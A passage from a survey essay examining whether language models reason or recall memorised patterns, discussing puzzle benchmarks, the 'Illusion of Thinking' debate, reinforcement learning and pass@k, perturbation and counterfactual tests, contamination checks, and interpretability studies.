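| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model that corrects nine out of ten slips moves down one row of the table. Small gains in reliability therefore let a model solve much longer problems. The table also shows that a constant slip rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse in accuracy, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

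### Letter puzzles and the "mirage"

A model's final answer does not always follow from its written steps. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a Gemini model that correctly called 1776 a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. They suspect that a chain of thought mostly reproduces patterns from the training data. To test this, they trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained.

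The models transformed strings of four letters. One operation replaces each letter by the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other shifts every letter one place to the right and moves the last one to the front, which turns APPLE into EAPPL. Each problem names two operations in order, and the model writes the string after the first operation and then the final answer. On familiar pairs of operations, the models were always right. On new pairs, the written step and the answer came apart:

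| Training pairs | Test pair | Written step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except replace–replace | Replace, then replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| One order of replace and shift | The opposite order | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model wrote the steps in the order it had learned, and the answer is right because the two operations give the same result in either order. In the first row, it carried out the first replacement correctly and then went wrong. In training, whenever the first operation was a replacement, the next was a shift. The data therefore fit both the rule "after a replacement, shift" and the rule "follow the instruction", much as the robots' training scenes fit more than one rule.

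Changes in length and format also caused failures. After training on four-letter strings, the models got no string of three or five letters right, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with two operations could not solve problems with one or three. Inserting random tokens into the problem hurt performance more than deleting tokens did, especially among the letters and the names of the operations.

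Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage", but several of their tests cannot support such a general claim. In some, the problem names an operation that never occurred in training, so no learner could know what it does. Others use letters that the model never had to write in training, which small transformers are known to struggle with even when they have learned the rule. Some tests train the model on a single length. This also prevented generalisation in counting experiments by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, whose models did generalise after training on varied lengths. Tests with only two operations allow just four pairs, far less variety than the networks of Redhardt and colleagues needed before they could combine familiar parts.

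The models also began solving a new transformation after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the data for it, or roughly 70 strings. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But the same quick improvement would also be expected if the models had already learned most of the procedure and lacked only the meaning of the new name.

They also prove that the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the two distributions. This upper limit allows the error to grow but does not show that it must.

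The letter experiments give a reason for caution when interpreting large models' written reasoning, because a model can write a correct step without using it or reach a correct answer through unsound steps. The experiments do not show how often this happens in large models. Results were similar with larger models and other sampling settings, but every model tested had learned only this one task.

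Pretrained models can transfer reasoning much further. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on worked solutions to purely symbolic problems, such as finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The models improved by up to 14.6 points on tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and fact checking. Training on deduction transferred best. The test tasks share almost no surface patterns with the formulas, so copying them cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from a more careful style of working, since larger models wrote the solutions.

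### Four puzzles that grow

Tests on released models avoid the problem of scale but lose control over the training data. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the critique from Apple, used puzzles that can grow without any change in their rules, and checked every move with a simulator. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, there were three others:

- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
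- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but every model scored close to zero on large ones.

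Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had most of their allowance left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the prompt included the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

For the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary slips may be enough to explain the collapse. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks. If every move had the same chance of error, that chance was about 0.7%, which predicts success rates of 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine, where R1 did collapse. Slips would also explain why providing the algorithm did not help, since a model that already uses the right method gains little from being given it.

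A constant slip rate fits the timing of first errors less well. It would put the first mistake at about the same move on average for 10 and 12 disks, but Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

Occasional slips cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. Performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 moves. A model would have to get about a third of its moves wrong to bring the success rate down to 1%. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so they seldom appeared in the models' training data. If so, familiarity matters more than the length of the solution. The River Crossing collapse is a better argument for the role of recall than the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi.

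### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The first well-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. Its most damaging point was that the original test had marked models as wrong on impossible problems, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes, but they point out that the collapse began at three pairs, which does have a solution.

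Lawsen also blamed the collapse on output limits. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. An early version of the comment assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves throughout their reasoning, which would make them reach the limit much sooner. In a later version, Lawsen withdrew that assumption and accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit.

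The revised explanation is that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model described the pattern and stopped "to avoid making this too long". *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar on generated mathematics problems, where some failures came from skipping tedious calculations rather than from bad arithmetic. This could explain part of the falling effort, but not the illegal moves early in an answer. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

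Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the test was too small for a reliable percentage. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they had worked it out themselves, because the recursive program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues object that running a program doesn't test a model's own reasoning. That is true for a model working without tools, but their result then shows a failure to carry out the method, which is narrower than a failure to understand the puzzle.

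Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions had a harder task than the scoring required.

### Shorter answers, tools and less randomness

The length of the answers does not seem to be the main problem, because dividing them into short ones did not prevent failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. With ten attempts at each size, the model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with as few as four. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

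On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini easily solved the versions with a two-person boat, the sizes at which the Apple study's models had collapsed. It also reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and the same trip repeats until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings and always keeps each actor with their own agent. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Gemini's success shows that not all reasoning models of the time collapsed at small sizes, and that a long solution can be easy if it repeats a simple pattern.

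In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed the need to keep track of the disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The model moved one disk at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on puzzles with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and then repeated the same moves. The results come from single runs. The models were also versions without long reasoning, so the results tell us less about reasoning models. Still, they suggest that models writing a complete solution were partly reciting a memorised sequence, which is easier for them than solving the puzzle from an arbitrary position.

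A model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and critics had suggested that these random draws cause the errors in long answers. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested this by rerunning R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. R1 then collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9 on Tower of Hanoi, and at 4 blocks instead of 30 on Blocks World.

This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but errors could still accumulate, because the most likely token can also be wrong. The check also rests on few answers. The Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, so without randomness R1 essentially produces a single answer per size, and one early mistake makes the score for that size zero.

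On balance, the Tower of Hanoi results show that the models execute a familiar method unreliably, and output limits explain little of this. The River Crossing results depend heavily on the model and the version of the puzzle. The models in this exchange date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are no guide to where models of late 2026 would fail, if they do.

### What many attempts reveal

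Reinforcement learning gave these models much of their skill at long reasoning. It may have added new abilities, or it may have made them more likely to find solutions they could already produce occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems a model rarely solves.

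Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none. Its average pass@1 has risen from 3.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead for small $k$, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the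 solutions that the trained models wrote.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where only the final answer counts. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. A lucky guess is even less likely to succeed in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

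For long tasks, however, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy per move on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi from 99% to 99.9%. Its chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 256 attempts would rise from less than 1% to almost certain. This would look like a new ability on pass@256, although the model had only become better at moves it usually got right before.

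Results from *The Illusion of Thinking* also suggest that the pattern depends on difficulty. Given the same total number of tokens, models with and without long reasoning reached similar pass@k on MATH500, an older set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models did better on harder and newer competition problems, and on puzzles of medium size. Reinforcement learning is not the only difference between the two groups of models, so these results are only indirect evidence about its effects.

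### Why the hardest problems teach nothing

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might stay close to what the base model can do. In the common method GRPO, a model makes several attempts at a problem, each with a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

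Here $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time.

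Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get a training signal from such problems. They sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of a model's ability. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved, and trained it on a teacher model's solutions to these 20. Next, they used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

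For five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can solve. It also shows that only a little outside help may be needed, though these models did receive some.

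Problems that have become too easy are useless too, because eight correct attempts also have an advantage of zero. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that the share of such problems reached about 75% during training, leaving roughly 3,000 useful problems out of 12,000. They made the easy ones harder by chaining them together. For example, if the answer to the first problem is 7, they call that answer X, define Y as X − 6, and replace a 1 in the second problem with Y.

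With the same number of training problems, chaining raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 23.3% to 27.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 25.2% to 47.7% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the models could solve any problems they couldn't solve before, even with repeated attempts.

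### Can rewards teach composition?

Experiments with artificial skills can answer that more directly, because the researchers know which combinations a model has practised, but their results conflict. Yuan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to nest string-transforming functions that it already knew individually. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a great deal if the model had first studied worked examples with two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve every part.

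A lack of learning signal may reconcile the two findings. Training can reinforce a combination of two skills only if the model sometimes produces it by chance. Whether the model learns to combine skills would then depend on how often it already did so before this training.

What a model practises also affects how well it generalises. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. One group practised single insertions and deletions, and another practised sequences of them. Practising sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, whereas practising single operations helped little with sequences. The gap between the groups was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On these tasks, models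 did the single operations almost perfectly, but those that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the complete tasks got longer.

He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the chance of failing a task of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations. The factor $C_T$ is at least $T$, and grows if the sequence leads to situations that were rare in the practice data. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 20% at best. If some situation is five times as common in the sequences as in the practice data, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative. Errors don't accumulate when going from whole sequences to single operations, because a model that completes whole sequences must usually get the first step right.

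Training on sequences of 5 to 10 operations also generalised to sequences of up to 30, though accuracy fell with length. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, accuracy was high at the trained lengths but fell much more sharply beyond them. The gains were modest on tasks that required a skill missing from training.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown to test longer problems separately from new combinations. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (3 + 5) × (10 − 4) and 3 × (20 − (8 ÷ 2)) both make 48, but the first has two balanced parts, while the second nests each calculation inside the right-hand side of another. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions of unfamiliar shapes. They learned balanced shapes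 first and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right.

On older tests of composition, reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on SCAN, COGS and two similar datasets. On SCAN commands longer than those in training, a Llama model improved from 11.9% to 18.5% with a reward for correct answers, and to 23.4% with partial credit. On COGS, the reward for correct answers raised its score from 81.1% to 83.9%. With many attempts per problem, the two training methods performed about equally well, much as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics.

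### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

Sun and colleagues distinguished three kinds of generalisation in mathematics. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder case, such as counting the rectangles inside a 12-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones. Compositional generalisation combines two methods learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires replacing a practised method with a better one.

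One of their examples of the last kind is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters, each available $n-1$ times. Listing the cases one by one works well on training problems with small numbers. The quick solution starts from all $3^n$ words and subtracts the three that would use a single letter $n$ times, which gives $3^n - 3$.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. Exploratory generalisation improved most. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained difficulty and reached 83% on harder puzzles. But on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% whether training covered the two easiest levels or the four easiest.

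Combining methods was much harder. Accuracy on one geometry skill rose from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that merged two trained skills typically rose by less than 6 points. As in He and colleagues' experiments, practising the skills separately did not teach the model to combine them. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly reinforces patterns specific to a task. This test probably doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the model never practised combined problems. He and colleagues and Park and colleagues both saw wider gains when training included them.

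On transformative problems, the trained model often scored zero. When the task was to find the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on conventional problems by 56 points but lowered it on unconventional ones from 70% to 40%. Training had rewarded a single method, and the model used it even where it worked badly. A training set that rewards several methods might avoid this, but Sun and colleagues tested only narrow training sets on a fairly small model.

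## Tests that separate reasoning from recall

On an ordinary test, a language model gets the same mark whether it remembered an answer or worked it out. To tell the two apart, researchers change familiar problems so that a remembered answer would be wrong, or keep part of a rule out of the training data. Others search that data for the test questions, or examine the model's internal activity as it answers.

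### New names, new numbers and a useless clause

A perturbation test changes details of a problem that should not affect how it is solved. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. It also added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. The first and last rows below paraphrase one of its problems, and the middle row is an invented variant.

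| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clause | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 190 |
| New name and numbers | Mia picks 31 plums on Friday, 40 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 133 |
| Irrelevant clause | Oliver picks the same kiwis, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average | 190 |

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These are the scores, in percent, of four of the 25 models:

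| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The drops in score when names and numbers were changed are weak evidence for this, because a 100-question test is noisy. A model that can solve 85% of all such problems could score anywhere from about 78% to 92% on a sample of 100 by chance alone. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) criticised the original significance test for treating the score on the 100 problems as exact.

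In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver who understood a problem would get every version right, so its success should not vary by chance. But a child who knows the method can still slip sometimes, and would also do better on some versions than on others.

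Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models and fitted each one's answers with the equation

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2\,\gamma + u_{\text{question}}$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a changed version and 0 for an original, and $u$ accounts for each question's own difficulty. $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the text, so for Oliver's first problem it is $\log 44 + \log 58$, or about 3.4. Without $\gamma$, only eight of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the changed versions. Those versions tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, and including $\gamma$ removed the effect for four of the eight models.

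Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic could not be the problem, because Gemma2-9B got 98.3% of its written calculations right on the new versions and 98.9% on the originals. But if each problem takes four calculations, that difference alone would lower the score by about two points, out of a total drop of eight.

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on the typical set of variants, so the effect may be real even where it misses statistical significance. However, all 25 answered the same 100 original questions. If those happen to be slightly easier than the variants, every model will tend to do better on them, whether or not it has seen them before.

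The drops in accuracy after an irrelevant clause is added are far too large to be noise, but many such clauses may be ambiguous. Apple did not release its clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with 945 new ones from Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, a drop indistinguishable from zero. In one rejected clause, officials later confirmed that three of a player's baskets were two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a sensible reader might well take into account.

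Both studies tested GPT-4o, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. The filter can also remove evidence of the failure, because a clause that confuses one language model will often confuse another. Ambiguity doesn't account for every mistake either, since a count of kiwis should include the small ones.

### Real and invented facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tried the same approach on longer texts and newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept the texts coherent. For example, if an article reports 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Some questions have no answer in the text,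 and the model should decline to answer them. The rest can be answered from the text alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, scored 95.7% on the real texts and 92.3% on the invented ones. That small gap means it made 78% more errors on the invented texts. Across the nine models, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. The study's headline gap of 15.7 points is the weakest model's result on one type of question.

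The loss was larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points for every model, on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the text. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine models dropped significantly, so the strangeness of the invented names probably does not explain the whole gap.

The models rarely ignored the text and answered from memory. Doing so with an invented text would produce the real-world answer, and such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to the reasoning questions. Familiar facts seem to help indirectly, perhaps because the model can check what it reads against what it knows, as a historian could. Accuracy was lower still when only about half the facts were invented, and real and false ones contradicted each other.

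The effect also appears outside reasoning, since six of the nine models did significantly worse even at finding a fact that the text states outright. MemoReason therefore shows that current models work better with familiar material, but not that they need it.

### Changed rules and unfamiliar chess positions

Counterfactual tasks change the rules of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the 2023 study that included sums in unusual number bases, used 11 such tasks. In one, the knights and bishops swap places at the start of a chess game, and the model has to say whether an opening is legal. GPT-4 and three other models often did better than chance under the new rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. The study also used simpler control questions to check whether the models had understood the change.

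The models did worse on such tasks but did not fail completely. This means they can do more than recite, but don't apply every stated rule equally well. People would probably show the same pattern, since most add faster and more accurately in base ten than in base eight.

Chess also allows a rough measure of how unfamiliar a problem is, because databases record millions of games. Pleiss and colleagues used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Known openings had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Other positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and were missing from the database. For the least familiar kind, a program placed pieces on the board at random. The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move, in percent:

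| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to apply in some positions than in others. On a random board, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal, while a popular reply to a known opening is always legal. Almost half of Claude's recorded illegal moves are also answers in invalid notation. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results show what they do when they answer almost at once.

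The study tested longer reasoning only with GPT-5. It scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position according to a chess engine, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning effort, the average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in known openings and from about 846 to 299 on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, partly because the loss on random boards grew from 16 to 25 times the loss in openings. But that ratio rose because the loss in openings came close to zero, and reasoning reduced the loss by far more points on random boards than in openings.

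In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own transformer, so they could be certain which positions were new to it. The model has 270 million parameters and learned from about 528 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three queens, and every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. The model can choose illegal moves.

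| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| More pieces than normal | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

What the model had learned about how the pieces move clearly carried over to boards it had never seen. The last row is weaker evidence of this, because Black has only a king on those boards, so White can never be in check and only has to move a piece correctly. Pins are a harder test, because a pinned piece may not move if that would expose its own king. Of the 342 unfamiliar puzzles with a pinned piece, the model wrongly moved the pinned piece in only four.

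The model's choice of moves carried over less well. The last column exaggerates the difference, because a starting position allows many good moves. In 89% of the shuffled starting positions, the model's move was among Stockfish's top ten. Whole games are a fairer test. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against a related engine, although 96% of its moves were legal.

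The model did as well in Chess960 (rated 1571) as in ordinary chess (1550) when it played people and programs on the website Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings, so they lose the same advantage in Chess960. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 version of the study, calls the model's rule-based reasoning robust and its strategic reasoning more limited.

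On unusual boards, a specialised transformer can follow the rules of chess, while much larger language models often break them. The two studies used different boards, but the contrast suggests that language models fail because of their training more than their architecture.

### A rule with a missing entry

A determined sceptic can say that the model blended similar examples in all these tests. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task in which blending gives the wrong answer. The task uses a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. Here, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise becomes 0. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training and asked a two-layer transformer to predict it.

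Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000 gives 0. If every pattern votes for its own outcome, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ for one, two or three differing cells, the votes for the correct outcome minus the votes against it are

$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3 \le 0$$

Similarity therefore never favours the right answer, whichever pattern is missing. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods of interpolation.

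The training data still contain indirect evidence of the hidden outcome. The model predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next. If it guesses the hidden outcome wrongly, some later cells are wrong too, and training does correct those. The transformer recovered the missing outcome in 47 of 60 long training runs, but in only 8 of 80 shorter ones. With a wider rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded. No runs succeeded when the model had to predict only one step, which removes the indirect evidence.

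The result disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar inputs, but it is less surprising than the title suggests. A plain table with eight adjustable entries, trained on the same four-step predictions, could probably fill in the missing entry too, because the later cells determine it. The model also found the entry through many small changes to its weights during training, rather than by working out a new rule while answering a question.

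A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Gray trained a transformer on chains of two whole-number operations, chosen from a set of seven, and withheld one of the 49 possible pairs. The model was trained on each operation in other pairs, so the experiment tests new combinations of known operations. The model had to infer from the numbers which operations were involved and then apply them to a new number. For four withheld pairs that Gray analysed in detail, it was right 28% to 73% of the time, while the best interpolation method reached 18%. Without written intermediate results, the model's accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%.

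### Searching for the test questions

Gray knew exactly what the model had been trained on. For most language models, researchers have to rely on contamination checks, which can disagree widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applied two of them to the same 513 questions from MMLU. One searched the web and flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. The other hid a wrong answer option or a word of the question, asked six models to restore it, and flagged 72.5% of the questions on average.

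Neither figure measures how much the models remember. The web search covers only a few snippets, misses rewordings and does not check the training data itself. The guessing test overcounts, because a fluent reader can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The exact wording of a wrong option is much harder to guess, and the models reproduced it in 14.2% of cases.

Even that average includes a zero for DeepSeek's R1, which answered only 29% of ordinary four-option questions correctly, barely more than chance. R1 is much stronger than that, so the software probably failed to read its answers correctly.

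The same study had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. Average accuracy fell by five points, though GPT-4o gained nine points on its own rewordings. The average drop could mean that the models relied on the original wording, or that some of the reworded questions were worse.

Even a perfect search of the training data would not show whether a model reasoned or recalled. A model may have seen a question and still worked out the answer, or it may have learned the solution from a text that shares no wording with the question, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for Olmo 3. Hidden test sets avoid direct copies but not this kind of overlap. Measuring activity inside the model might eventually help. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that unusual inputs, even ones with small typos, make language models activate more irrelevant concepts, which gives a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is.

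### Tracing an answer inside the model

With access to the training documents and the weights, researchers can estimate which documents contributed to an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million of their training documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if document $d$ counted slightly more in training:

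$$I(d) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p(\text{answer})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(d)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A document has a large influence when training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical problems, the figures were about 7% and zero. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to others with different numbers, and many of these documents explained the method or contained code for it. The models had apparently learned the method from such texts. The 5 million documents are only a small part of the training data, so some answers may have been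 elsewhere.

A stored method can differ from the textbook one. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B does arithmetic using many neurons with crude, overlapping patterns. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that 6 and 9 give a final 5, and together they produced 95. The part that handles 6 and 9 was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal volume, so it was not a stored answer to one sum. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

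The same researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before it answered Austin, and when they replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. However, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these may be unusually clear cases.

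Reinforcement learning could add more general reasoning. Nagar and Tan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* by training three small language models on tic-tac-toe. Before training, the models found the best move at most 8% of the time, even with help formatting their answers. Afterwards, they found it 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up.

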